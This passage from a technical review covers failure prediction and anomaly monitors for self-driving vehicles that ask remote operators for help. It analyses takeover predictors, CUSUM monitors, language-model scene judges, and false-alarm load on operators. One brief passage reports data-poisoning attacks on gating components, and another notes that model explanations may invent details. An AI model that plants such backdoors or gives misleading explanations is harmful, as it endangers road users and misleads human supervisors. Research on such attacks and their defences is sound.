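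The group then added camera images. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022) reports an accuracy above 85% in predicting failures seven seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 20%, on 14 hours of BMW driving. For his dissertation, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), Kuhn used six months of test drives and added the paths the car's software had planned. The table gives the average accuracy for each type of input.

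| Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vehicle state, such as speed, steering angle and acceleration | 78.8% |
| Planned paths | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| Average of the three failure probabilities | 89.1% |

Images, the planned path and the vehicle state complement each other because they change at different times. Images can show a crowded intersection several seconds before the car reaches it. The planned path changes next, sometimes seconds before the car's motion does. The vehicle state shows sudden braking or swerving only just before the takeover. The combined predictor caught more than 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate below 15%.

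These results seem to conflict with the audit by Advani and colleagues, which found the car's motion and planned path more useful, but the studies differ. Kuhn tried to predict takeovers several seconds ahead, when the car may still be moving normally, and his image model learned directly from camera recordings.

Seven seconds' warning could be enough for a remote human to advise the vehicle. At 35 mph, a car covers about 110 metres in that time and needs 41 metres to stop gently, so it could request help and keep driving for about four seconds before braking. A truck at 65 mph would have only about two seconds. The remote human could not take over driving in that time, because drivers in studies Kuhn cites needed up to 40 seconds to regain control of a car that had been driving itself. Kuhn mentions remotely operated taxis as a use for failure prediction, but these would have to slow down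 or stop before the operator took over.

False alarms are a bigger problem. According to the Technical University of Munich's press release *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, the researchers analysed about 2,500 takeovers. The ten-second clips before them add up to almost seven of the dataset's 14 hours. So about half of the test material apparently led up to a takeover, whereas almost none of a mature fleet's driving does.

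*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) reports about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Waymo and Cruise in the 24 months from December 2017. At an average of 30 mph, that is one disengagement in 333 hours, or in 120,000 ten-second clips. A false alarm rate of 15% per clip would produce about 18,000 false alarms for each disengagement, or 54 an hour. Many would fall in neighbouring clips, and the vehicle could merge them, but even if this removed nine in ten, each car would still make more than five unnecessary requests an hour.

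### Why takeovers are scarce and unreliable training data

As driving software improves, there are fewer failures to learn from. At Waymo's and Cruise's rate, a million miles would contain about 100 disengagements. Less mature systems have more. *Arguing Machines* (2017) uses data from 420 hours of driving with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, which include 6,500 disengagements, or about one every four minutes. Many of those may have been unrelated to danger, since a driver can also take the wheel for convenience.

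Companies also keep most of the useful recordings to themselves. California's public reports list the date, place and cause of each disengagement and the miles each vehicle drove, but a predictor needs the sensor data from the seconds before each disengagement. Kuhn and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no public data on real disengagements existed, so they relied on BMW for data. Once a company removes its test drivers, it gets no more takeovers from inside the car and would have to learn from collisions, requests for help and the sessions that remote staff opened themselves.

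The labels are also noisy because drivers supervise imperfectly. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes passive disengagements, which the vehicle starts after detecting a problem, from active ones, in which the driver intervenes although the vehicle has detected nothing. A clip is mislabeled as a failure if a nervous driver brakes for a cyclist the car was about to yield to, and as a success if the car passes a cyclist much too closely and the driver doesn't react.

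Active disengagements are more valuable training examples for a vehicle that has to ask for help because they show problems that the software overlooked. A predictor trained mostly on passive disengagements would learn to anticipate the software's own alarm. It might give the remote agent a few more seconds, but it would catch few kinds of failure that the software doesn't already detect.

The labels also change with the driver and the software. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that some disengagements are planned tests, and that drivers are likely to react more slowly as they come to trust the vehicle. A driver who trusts the vehicle may therefore not take over in a situation where a new driver would have. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that engineers may change the threshold for automatic disengagement when they update the software. A predictor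 trained before the update would then forecast the limits of the old software.

One remedy is to judge each takeover afterwards. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes observers who watched public videos of test drives and imagined what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. They could then discard needless takeovers and rate the severity of the rest. This still depends on human judgement, but observers can replay a scene that the driver had only a second or two to judge. The method misses dangerous moments when nobody took over.

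Even perfect labels would cover only events that have already happened. TUM acknowledges that the system can recognise only the kinds of situations it has seen before. A supervised predictor therefore needs to work alongside a novelty monitor.

### Watching the errors of the vehicle's own forecasts

Forecasts of other road users can be checked without human labels. If the vehicle predicts that the car ahead will be 30 metres further on in three seconds, its sensors can measure the error three seconds later. A monitor can watch these errors for a lasting increase. The standard tool is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, mentioned earlier as a way to ignore brief peaks in a novelty score.

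Let the errors be e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. Suppose they follow a probability density f in ordinary driving and a different density g after some unknown moment. An error that is likelier under g than under f is evidence of a change, and the logarithm of g(e)/f(e) measures how strong that evidence is. If the change happened at step k, the total evidence at step t is

S(k, t) = log(g(eₖ)/f(eₖ)) + … + log(g(eₜ)/f(eₜ))

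Nobody knows k, so the test uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. The best sum at step t either extends the best sum from the previous step or starts again from zero. The monitor therefore has to store only one number, W:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + log(g(eₜ)/f(eₜ))), with W₀ = 0

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, centred on 1 metre in ordinary driving and 2 metres after the change. The logarithm then simplifies to e − 1.5. Successive errors of 0.8, 1.3, 2.4, 1.9 and 2.7 metres give W the values 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.5.

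After the change, e − 1.5 averages 0.5, so W rises by about 0.5 per error and reaches the threshold after a delay of about b/0.5 errors. In general, the average step after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D of g from f, which measures how easy the two densities are to tell apart. The delay is then about b/D.

The rate of false alarms is limited because the ratio g(e)/f(e) averages 1 in ordinary driving. The product of these ratios from any fixed starting point is a martingale, like the product of p-values in the novelty monitors, and its chance of ever reaching exp(b) is at most 1 in exp(b). On average, at least exp(b) steps pass before a false alarm. The delay therefore grows in proportion to the threshold b, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially.

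With ten errors a second and D = 0.5, a threshold of 6.9 gives a false alarm every 1,000 errors on average, or every 100 seconds, and a delay of about 1.4 seconds. Doubling the threshold to 13.8 reduces false alarms to one every million errors, or about every 28 hours, and increases the delay to only 2.8 seconds. For a request to a remote human, the lower false-alarm rate would justify the extra 1.4 seconds. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that engineers know both densities.

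In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) tested CUSUM on three collections of real traffic recordings. ApolloScape and nuScenes cover cities, and NGSIM covers highways. They took 2,500 scenes from each and used two forecasting networks. To create unfamiliar scenes, they slightly changed one past position of a neighbouring vehicle to mislead the forecast. This raised one network's average position error on ApolloScape from 1.68 to 4.15 metres.

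They then set every monitor to the same mean time between false alarms and measured the worst-case average delay on ApolloScape.

| Monitor | What engineers must know about the errors | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Full distributions before and after the change | 3 errors |
| CUSUM | Full distribution before, mean and variance after | 5 errors |
| CUSUM | Means and variances before and after | 8 errors |
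| Z-score, which compares each error with a moving average | Nothing in advance | 15 errors |
| Chi-square test | Expected distributions | 50 errors |

The claim that CUSUM detects changes 95% faster than classical methods is roughly right for the best version of CUSUM compared with the chi-square test. That version was 80% faster than the z-score, and it requires the distribution of errors after the change, which engineers rarely have.

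For that case, Guo and colleagues propose a version that assumes only a minimum increase in the error. The assumed increase has to be modest. When the real increase was 2.5, the test detected it with an assumed increase of 1, but not with 5 or 10. The bell-curve example shows why. If engineers assume an increase of s, the test subtracts s/2 from each error's excess over the ordinary average, so W climbs only if the real increase is more than s/2. With an assumed increase of 5, W has no upward trend when the real increase is 2.5.

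Prediction errors in real traffic are not independent. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, found that the errors alternate between a low and a high level even in familiar driving. A busy roundabout, for example, can keep them high for a while, and a simple CUSUM may mistake this for a change.

Their monitor therefore compares patterns of errors. It forms pairs of consecutive errors, which show how quickly the error level switches, and collects them in blocks of 50 errors, or about five seconds. For each block, it computes the maximum mean discrepancy from ordinary driving, which compares how similar the pairs are within each group with how similar they are across the two groups. The monitor subtracts 0.05 from this discrepancy, adds the result to a running sum that can't go below zero, and raises an alarm when the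 sum passes a threshold. It doesn't need a model of errors after the change.

The following table compares it with the best CUSUM version from 2024. FPR95 is again the false alarm rate at 95% detection.

| Dataset | AUROC, 2024 CUSUM | AUROC, 2026 monitor | FPR95, 2024 CUSUM | FPR95, 2026 monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (highway) | 0.85 | 0.93 | 41% | 24% |
| nuScenes (mixed city traffic) | 0.79 | 0.89 | 48% | 31% |
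| ApolloScape (dense city traffic) | 0.73 | 0.84 | 56% | 39% |

The improvement is consistent, but a false alarm rate of 24% to 39% is still far too high for requests to a control room. Guo and Su also report delays 15% to 35% shorter than those of earlier sequential monitors at a comparable mean time between false alarms. Their tables give that mean time as about 1 or 2 without a unit, so it cannot be converted into false alarms per hour. When no monitor was given the distribution after the change, the 2024 version with an assumed minimum increase did just as well, with a delay of 16.4 against 16.7. For errors with more extreme values, the delay grew by 6% and 9% according to the text, but by 17% and 18% according to the table.

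Both studies tested artificial changes to recorded paths. Guo and Su moved vehicles by half a metre on average, and the forecast error still rose by about 148%. These tests show that the monitors can detect when forecasts get worse, but they don't show whether the vehicle would have driven dangerously as a result. The 2024 study also measured the error for one arbitrarily chosen neighbouring vehicle, which might be a car turning off the road.

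An alarm about a single sudden movement would come too late to be much use to a remote human. A five-second block adds to the three-second wait for a forecast's full error, and by then a car at 35 mph could be 125 metres further on. The method suits conditions that last, such as a snow-covered district where other drivers behave differently. A remote agent could decide whether the vehicle should continue there or take another route. But Guo and colleagues deliberately made their scenes hard for people to recognise as unusual. An agent looking at the camera feed might see ordinary traffic, so the vehicle should also respond by itself, for example by slowing down and leaving more space.

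### Counting only the errors that change the planned path

If a self-driving vehicle mispredicts the path of a car turning off the road, the error doesn't matter unless it changes how the vehicle drives. Sinha and colleagues called for "goal-oriented" measures that trace how a network's uncertainty passes through the rest of the software and affects the task. They posed this as a research question and did not build such a monitor. They also judged that the failure monitors available in 2022 often were not goal-oriented, relied on rules of thumb, or could not be verified under unfamiliar conditions.

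An engineer could build such a monitor by running the planner more than once. Suppose the detector gives a 30% probability to an object on the pavement and the same probability to an object in the lane 80 metres ahead. The planner first plans a path as if neither were there, then plans again with each object added. The object on the pavement doesn't change the path, so the monitor ignores it. The object in the lane would make the car brake, so the monitor takes the uncertainty about it into account.

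The monitor can turn this into a score by multiplying the probability p that the object is real by the harm of ignoring it:

score = p × (cost of the current path if the object is real − cost of the best path if the object is real)

Suppose the penalty is 100 points for hitting the object and 2 for a gentle stop. The object in the lane scores 0.3 × 98, or about 29, and the one on the pavement scores 0. At a probability of only 5%, an object in the lane would still score 4.9. The monitor can therefore react to an unlikely but serious danger, but a detector that often reports phantom objects in the lane, even at low probability, would cause many false alarms.

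How long errors last also matters, since occasional ones may be tolerable. Sinha and colleagues ask how many missed detections in a row it takes to cause a failure. A monitor could call a human only after the planned path had differed for several frames, but brake at once if the object was already close.

*Arguing Machines* tests a related idea. It compares Autopilot with a second network that steers directly from camera images, and treats disagreement between them as a warning. It used the 6,500 disengagements to test whether disagreement pointed to difficult situations. Kuhn credits Fridman and colleagues with predicting Autopilot disengagements five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy, but notes that Autopilot was a highway system that a driver had to supervise. A perception error that changes neither system's steering causes no disagreement. The second network also learned from drives in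 which Autopilot was steering, so it may have picked up some of the same errors.

Comparing planned paths gives the remote human a specific question to answer. In the Austin school-bus case, "yes" meant waiting and "no" meant driving on. A monitor that identifies which doubtful object changes the path can highlight that object and send a question only about it. At 35 mph, an object 80 metres ahead is about five seconds away, and the car has roughly two and a half seconds before it must start braking to stop gently. If no answer arrives by then, the car can brake and wait.

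The method depends on the perception system detecting at least some sign of the object. If a child stands hidden behind a van and the sensors return nothing, the planner has no alternative to compare. A second sensor can help when it detects something the first one missed, for example when lidar returns points from a lane that the camera network classifies as clear. The method also assumes that the planner would choose well given the right information, which was apparently not true in most of the collisions Seyam and colleagues studied.

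## Language and vision-language models that judge whether a scene is odd

A scene can mislead a vehicle even though it contains only familiar objects and the perception software has labelled each one correctly. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call such a scene a semantic anomaly. In one of their examples, a Tesla drove behind a truck carrying inactive traffic lights, and the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. Other Teslas braked for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards.

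The monitors described so far would probably miss both cases. The object detector is confident because the truck's cargo really is traffic lights. The training images contain plenty of trucks and traffic lights, so a detector of unknown objects would not flag either one. The vehicle's mistake is treating the cargo as a signal for the road. A person knows that trucks carry goods and billboards show pictures. Language models learn many such facts from text, so researchers have tried using them as monitors.

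### Turning the scene into text

Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor checks the camera image twice a second. OWL-ViT, an object detector that can search for anything described in words, compares the image with a long list of objects combined with phrases such as "near the road" or "on the bridge". The monitor puts the matches into a fixed prompt and sends it to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a language model that newer ones have long since replaced.

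The prompt lists four questions about each object: whether it is common on the road, whether it can influence the vehicle, whether the vehicle can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The language model answers them in writing, labels each object normal or anomalous, and then labels the whole scene. The prompt also includes a worked example in which a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon that the vehicle might mistake for a green light.

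The researchers tested the monitor in the CARLA simulator with 20 ordinary drives and 49 staged ones. The staged drives contained a stop sign on a billboard, a truck carrying a traffic light, or a strange object such as an elephant or a boat in the next lane. Because OWL-ViT made many mistakes on the simulated images, they also ran the test with corrected descriptions.

| | OWL-ViT's descriptions | Corrected descriptions |
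|---|---|---|
| Anomalies detected | 46 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| False alarm rate, all ordinary observations | 22% | 8% |
| False alarm rate, drives with ordinary stop signs | 9% | 3% |
| False alarm rate, drives with ordinary traffic lights | 46% | 15% |

At two checks a second, a false alarm rate of 22% means about 26 false alarms a minute, or almost ten even with perfect descriptions. The vehicle could merge alarms about the same object, but it would still have reason to ask for help at many ordinary junctions.

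The scoring also favours the monitor. The researchers counted a single alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view as a hit, but counted false alarms for each observation. A monitor that raised an alarm on a random 22% of observations would catch 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. But chance probably doesn't explain the result. Under the same scoring, a monitor that measured distance from ordinary images caught only 48% of the anomalies with a false alarm rate of 21%, and one that measured the object detector's uncertainty caught 30% with a rate of 7%.

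Some errors came from OWL-ViT, which described real stop signs as pictures on a billboard when the scene had no billboard. Others came from the language model, which flagged "a building by the road" because the building could block the vehicle's view, and accepted a stop sign on a billboard as normal because the vehicle "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". When the researchers changed the order of the objects in these two descriptions, both answers flipped.

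The language model receives only the list, so it cannot notice what the detector has left out, such as a child in the street. On ordinary drives, the monitor flagged 9% of the object detector's errors, compared with 80% for the uncertainty measure at a similar false alarm rate. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a similar problem in a warehouse. A robot needs 0.95 metres to stop but has only 0.8 metres of reliably clear space, because a pallet blocks its view. Its instruction to fetch a pallet is harmless, so a check on the wording would not catch the danger. The review, whose author runs the company STATE16, argues for a separate check on whether the robot's picture of the world is reliable enough to act on.

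Elhafsi and colleagues also tested whether the alarms predicted failure, using a robot arm that had to put coloured blocks into bowls. In 250 trials, they added an object that resembled a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The monitor raised an alarm in 113 of the 136 trials that failed (83%) and in 103 of the 114 that succeeded (90%). It was good at spotting the lookalikes, but its alarms were not useful for predicting whether the arm would fail.

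*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the same approach with several later language models and adds a confidence score to each label of "Normal" or "Anomaly". Engineers could set a threshold on this score, but they would first have to check how well it is calibrated.

### A fast alarm and a slower decision

A language model that writes out its reasoning takes seconds to answer. AESOP, the system presented in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), therefore uses a fast model to detect anomalies and a slower one to decide how to respond.

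1. Before the vehicle operates, engineers collect descriptions of ordinary scenes. A language model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the vehicle stores these lists.
2. During operation, the monitor converts each new description in the same way and compares it with the five most similar stored ones. It raises an alarm if the new description is less similar than about 95% of ordinary ones are to each other. "Traffic light on a truck" can lie far from every stored description even if trucks and traffic lights both appear in many of them.
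3. After an alarm, the slower language model receives the scene description and a list of possible fallbacks. It writes out its reasoning and chooses either to continue or to use one of the fallbacks.
4. While it works, the vehicle follows a path that keeps the fallbacks on the list within reach.

Suppose a car is travelling at 35 mph, a lay-by begins 60 metres ahead, and the slow model needs three seconds to answer. If the car keeps its speed, it will be 13 metres from the lay-by when the answer arrives, too close to slow down and turn in. If it brakes gently as soon as the alarm sounds, it will be 27 metres away and moving at about 15 mph, so it can still turn in, stop in its lane or drive on.

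Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle will reach the chosen fallback within a fixed time if a fallback was within reach at the start and the slow model answers before its deadline. The proof also assumes that the vehicle moves as its planner predicts and that it can stay safely in the fallback area after reaching it. A drone that has landed in a field meets the second condition more easily than a car on a hard shoulder, where another vehicle may already have stopped. The proof doesn't show that the language model chooses the right fallback.

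In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP reached the chosen landing area every time. A planner that kept fallback paths open but ignored the language model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a fallback only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. The simulations allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer, but in tests on a small computer of the kind used in robots, the language model often took much longer.

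| Step | Average time | Distance at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT describes the scene | 0.025 s | 0.4 m |
| MPNet (110 million parameters) makes the embedding | 0.028 s | 0.4 m |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) makes the embedding | 0.32 s | 5 m |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo reasons in writing, over the internet | 3.1 s | 49 m |
| GPT-4 reasons in writing, over the internet | 18.9 s | 295 m |

Language models have since become faster, but the delay remains. According to *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2026), a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, needs 0.5 to 2 seconds per answer on typical onboard hardware. The vehicle's control software has to finish each cycle in 0.02 to 0.1 seconds.

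Sinha and colleagues tested the fast alarm on the simulated billboards and truck-borne traffic lights from the 2023 study.

| Monitor | Input | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral embeddings | Corrected descriptions | 95% | 5% |
| MPNet embeddings | Corrected descriptions | 69% | 5% |
| GPT-4, answer only | Descriptions, apparently uncorrected | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, written reasoning | Images | 89% | 10% |
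| CLIP embeddings | Images | 86% | 5% |

In this test, the fast alarm outperformed GPT models, as the abstract claims, only when it used the corrected descriptions. With OWL-ViT's own descriptions, Mistral's accuracy was at best 70%, compared with 90% for GPT-4V working directly from the images. The researchers argue that a better-engineered vehicle would have more reliable object detection, and OWL-ViT did struggle with simulated images in particular. Still, the 95% accuracy with corrected descriptions depends on near-perfect perception, which is least likely in a strange scene.

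The false alarm rates also depended on having stored examples of ordinary drives along the routes where the anomalies later appeared. When the researchers left those routes out, Mistral's false alarm rate rose from 5% to 19%. The rate for CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, rose from 5% to 57% because its embeddings also reflect what a street looks like. Text descriptions leave out most of that visual detail, which is an advantage for a fleet that often enters new streets.

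Even a 5% false-alarm rate would trigger the slow model often. Describing a scene and embedding it with Mistral takes about a third of a second, so the monitor could make about three checks a second and would raise a false alarm every seven seconds on average. If these alarms were spread evenly and GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds to dismiss each one, the vehicle would spend about 30% of its time holding back while it waited for an answer. False alarms tend to come in runs, which would reduce that share. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the system could learn from dismissed alarms so that the same harmless object does not trigger another.

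Sinha and colleagues tested the slow model on written scenarios about an air taxi rather than on the simulated cars, where every anomaly required a response. In these scenarios, a fighter jet was dangerous and a plane on a known flight path was not. GPT-4 with written reasoning chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 82% and 28%. In a demonstration with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, and GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly let the drone land.

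A remote human could take the slow model's place, since the vehicle would already be slowing down and keeping fallback options available while it waited for an answer. But the planner needs a firm deadline for that answer, and a person's response time varies more than a computer's. The vehicle would need a default, such as stopping, if no answer arrived in time. Sinha and colleagues leave open how their system should choose a fallback in that case.

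### Detectors that a user steers with plain-language descriptions

Engineers can also use words to define what counts as unfamiliar. In *Language-Enhanced Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Jhong and colleagues, 2024), a user writes sentences that describe normal or abnormal driving conditions, and CLIP measures how similar each camera image is to each sentence.

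For example, if the sentences are "a clear, bright road" and "a dark road in fog", an ordinary image might have similarities of 0.30 and 0.18, and a foggy one 0.21 and 0.27. The detector averages these pairs over the ordinary images and measures how far each new pair lies from that average. It sets a threshold with a gamma distribution, as SelfOracle does. If an alarm sounds, an engineer can see which sentence the image resembled, which is not possible with a distance between ordinary image features.

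The familiar images in the test came from CARLA and showed a town at noon in clear weather. The unfamiliar images showed rain, snow, night, strong light or fog, or had blur, noise or changed contrast. Half of the test images were unfamiliar, so a detector that flagged every image would have an F1 score of 66.7%.

The best version, which used only descriptions of abnormal conditions, averaged 83.6%. ResNet, an image network that needs no sentences, averaged 81.9%, and SelfOracle averaged 73.7%. In rain, the best language version scored only 67.1%, about the same as flagging everything, while SelfOracle scored 88.0%. The small lead over ResNet is weak evidence for the method because the researchers tried 24 language versions and picked the best by its results on the test images.

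Descriptions of abnormal conditions worked better than descriptions of normal ones. That limits the method, because someone has to think of a hazard before describing it. It would suit a fleet that wants to start detecting a known problem quickly, such as flooded roads, without training a new network. The test included no semantic anomalies, so it doesn't show whether a description such as "traffic lights carried on a truck" would work.

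### Driving models that put hazards into words

Vision-language-action (VLA) models use a single network to turn camera images and language instructions into a driving path. Some write a short text first. SimLingo, for example, writes what it is about to do and why, and that text influences the path. This makes it possible to train a driving model to announce hazards.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with takeovers. SimLingo drove in CARLA while a second program ran alongside it. The second program took over for 2.5 seconds if SimLingo failed for half a second to slow down behind another vehicle, if a collision was less than a second away at current speeds, or if the car got stuck in heavy traffic.

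The researchers trained SimLingo on the program's driving and on more urgent text, changing labels such as "Decelerate to stay behind" to "Stop now to avoid a collision". They also attached these warnings to the second before each takeover so the model would learn to produce them earlier. They had no correct driving for that second, so they trained the model only on the text there. In a final stage, they rewarded the model for avoiding collisions and staying close to the program's path in short reconstructions of the takeover scenes.

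On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes, the driving score rose from 84.8 to 89.7 out of 100. The average time to collision, meaning the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed, rose by 11.76%. These results don't measure how often the model writes a warning when the road is harmless. The training signal was also unusually clean because the program that took over knew the exact position of everything in the simulator, whereas human test drivers sometimes intervene needlessly or too late.

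In the collision case, the warnings start about two seconds before the predicted impact, which is too late for a remote agent to respond. They are better suited to making the vehicle itself brake sooner.

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the driving model unchanged and supervises it from outside. Every five control steps, a small vision-language model proposes a task, such as passing an obstacle or giving way to an emergency vehicle. Other software checks the proposal against the objects the sensors have detected and rejects it if they don't match, which gives some protection against nonexistent hazards. If the task goes ahead, a specialised program can take over speed, steering or both, and a safety filter checks every command. For tasks such as merging, the driving model gets control back only after a monitored trial.

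On Longest6, a set of 36 routes that the researchers did not use during development, the system raised SimLingo's driving score from 22 to 47 and that of another model, AutoMoT, from 25 to 52. Supervision of this kind could reduce requests to remote staff, since one of the system's programs plans a way around obstacles and back into the lane. But the language model can choose from only five kinds of task, and none covers a scene that makes no sense. The system also has no step for asking a human, and would need one for cases its programs cannot handle.

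### Deciding when to run the language model

Running a large language model on every camera image takes a lot of computation, so some driving systems run one only when a small component, called a gate, scores the scene as difficult. DualDriveVLA, a system in Guo and Su's review, uses its language model on about 15% of scenes. It matches the planning score of a version that always uses the model and runs 1.9 times as fast.

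In a review published in August 2026, Guo and Su, who also built the forecast-error monitor described earlier, object that the decisions of such gates are in effect guesses about whether a scene is unfamiliar to the fast driving network. They find that developers have not checked these guesses against tests of distribution shift, which measure whether a scene differs from the training data, although suitable tests exist. One of the tests they name is their own, so they have an interest in recommending it, but the missing checks matter for any vehicle that relies on its language model to recognise strange scenes. If the gate classifies a truckload of traffic lights as routine, the language model never receives the image.

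Average results can hide this problem. AdaThinkDrive, which is trained to decide when to reason at length, cut computing time by 14%. According to Guo and Su, its evaluation covered efficiency but not what happens when the system wrongly treats a scene as easy. A proper test would mix rare scenes into ordinary driving and measure how many the gate missed and how often it ran the language model unnecessarily.

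Attackers can also target a gate. Guo and Su describe research in which attackers who tampered with 10% of the training data succeeded 90% of the time. Such tampering could make a vehicle behave badly when it passes a particular object.

### Whether a written reason helps the remote human

A language model could explain to a remote agent why the vehicle has asked for help. Elhafsi and colleagues suggest that their monitor could write structured questions for a supervisor. A question such as "There is a traffic light on the truck ahead. Should I ignore it?" is easier to respond to than an alarm with a score of 0.83. Neither they nor Sinha and colleagues tested whether such text helps people answer faster or more accurately.

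A wrong explanation could mislead the agent. If OWL-ViT mistakes a real stop sign for a picture on a billboard, the request might describe the sign as an advertisement, and an agent in a hurry might accept this and let the car drive through the junction. A neutral question, such as "Does this stop sign apply to us?", with the sign highlighted in the camera image, would leave the agent to decide. The agent could still answer wrongly, as one did when asked a clear question in the Austin school-bus case.

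The model's written explanation may also not give the real reason for the alarm. In AESOP, the distance between embeddings triggers the alarm, and the slow model then writes an explanation from the scene description without information about which object made the distance large. Elhafsi and colleagues found that their model's explanations often closely followed the examples in the prompt. Guo and Su attribute invented details to training, which rewards text that fits common language patterns even when it doesn't match what the cameras recorded.

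Researchers could test this by giving remote agents the same recorded scenes with and without an explanation, and by making some of the explanations wrong. They could then measure how much time the explanations save and how often agents accept a wrong one.

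## From score to request: thresholds, false alarms and operator capacity

A monitor may score the road ten times a second, but a remote operator needs many seconds to answer one question, so software has to turn the stream of scores into a small number of requests. It typically averages the score over a few frames, compares the average with the threshold, and merges alarms that occur close together. The vehicle then sends a request unless it has already resolved the problem itself.

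The meaning of a false alarm rate depends on whether consecutive alarms are merged. When Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle, the novelty monitor based on reconstruction error, they assumed that the first alarm would start a recovery procedure and did not count the false alarms that came directly after it. Their rate therefore counts approximately separate events, so it can be used to estimate how many requests a fleet would send.

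### False alarms per vehicle-hour

The estimate needs six assumptions, two of them invented.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a window | 3 seconds, so 1,200 an hour | SelfOracle tests |
| False alarm rate in normal driving | 0.3% of windows | SelfOracle tests, simulated sunshine |
| Detection rate | 55% | SelfOracle tests, simulated darkness and bad weather |
| Scenes that need help | 1 in 100 hours | Invented |
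| Vehicles per operator | 43 | Roughly the ratio that Waymo's disclosures imply |
| Operator's time per request | 30 seconds | Invented |

The number of false alarms follows from the first two:

false alarms per vehicle-hour = windows per hour × false alarm rate = 1,200 × 0.003 = 3.6

In 100 hours, the monitor raises 360 false alarms. One scene in that time needs help, and the monitor has a 55% chance of catching it, so it raises 0.55 justified alarms on average. Precision is 0.55 / (0.55 + 360), or about 0.15%, so operators would answer about 650 needless requests for each justified one.

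A lower threshold catches more failures but raises far more false alarms. The last column uses SelfOracle's false alarm rates in simulated dusk, rain, snow and fog.

| False alarm rate in sunshine | Scenes caught | False alarms per hour, sunshine | Precision, sunshine | False alarms per hour, changed light and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 55% | 3.6 | 0.15% | 70 |
| 4.2% | 76% | 50 | 0.015% | 161 |

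Over 100 sunny hours, the lower threshold adds about 4,700 false alarms and catches 0.21 more scenes. That is about 22,000 extra false alarms for each extra scene.

Precision depends heavily on the invented rate of one scene needing help per 100 hours. If such scenes came up once every ten hours, precision at the stricter setting would rise to only 1.5%, or one justified request in 66. The rate of 3.6 false alarms an hour would stay the same, because they come from ordinary driving.

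The figure of 3.6 false alarms an hour is uncertain. Stocco and Calzana recorded about 122,000 images in normal conditions across three driving networks. If the images were split equally, each network drove for about an hour, and the 0.3% rate for DAVE-2 comes from about four false alarms. That count is compatible with a true average anywhere between one and ten an hour.

For one request in ten to be justified, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm per 20 vehicle-hours, or one per 24,000 windows. To be 95% sure that a monitor meets this standard, engineers would need about 60 hours of ordinary driving with no false alarms.

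### How many requests an operator can answer

If one operator covers 43 vehicles and each vehicle raises 3.6 false alarms an hour, the operator would receive 155 requests an hour, or one every 23 seconds. At 30 seconds each, an operator can answer 120 an hour, so the backlog would grow by about 35 an hour. Answering every request would take 1.3 operators. At the lower threshold, a request would arrive every 1.7 seconds, and the same vehicles would need 18 operators. A justified request would come about once every four hours.

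An operator who could just keep up would still leave vehicles waiting, because requests arrive at irregular intervals. Call centres estimate the delay with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. Let N be the number of operators and A the load, meaning the requests per hour multiplied by the hours that each one takes. The probability that a request has to wait is

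P = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + X), where X = (Aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − A)

The average wait is P × (time per request) / (N − A). For one operator, P equals the load A, so at a load of 0.8 and 30 seconds per request, the average wait is 0.8 × 30 / 0.2, or 120 seconds.

| Share of time operators are busy | Average wait, 1 operator | Average wait, 10 operators sharing one queue |
|---|---|---|
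| 50% | 30 s | 0.2 s |
| 80% | 2 min | 6 s |
| 90% | 4.5 min | 20 s |
| 95% | 9.5 min | 50 s |

The wait roughly doubles between 90% and 95% utilization, although the operators do only about 6% more work. A shared queue helps a great deal at moderate load, because a vehicle rarely finds all ten operators busy. It cannot prevent overload, however, and ten operators with 430 vehicles would still receive 13 operators' worth of requests. The table also assumes that requests arrive independently, that no vehicle withdraws one, and that answer times vary widely around 30 seconds. If every answer took exactly 30 seconds, the waits for a single operator would be half as long.

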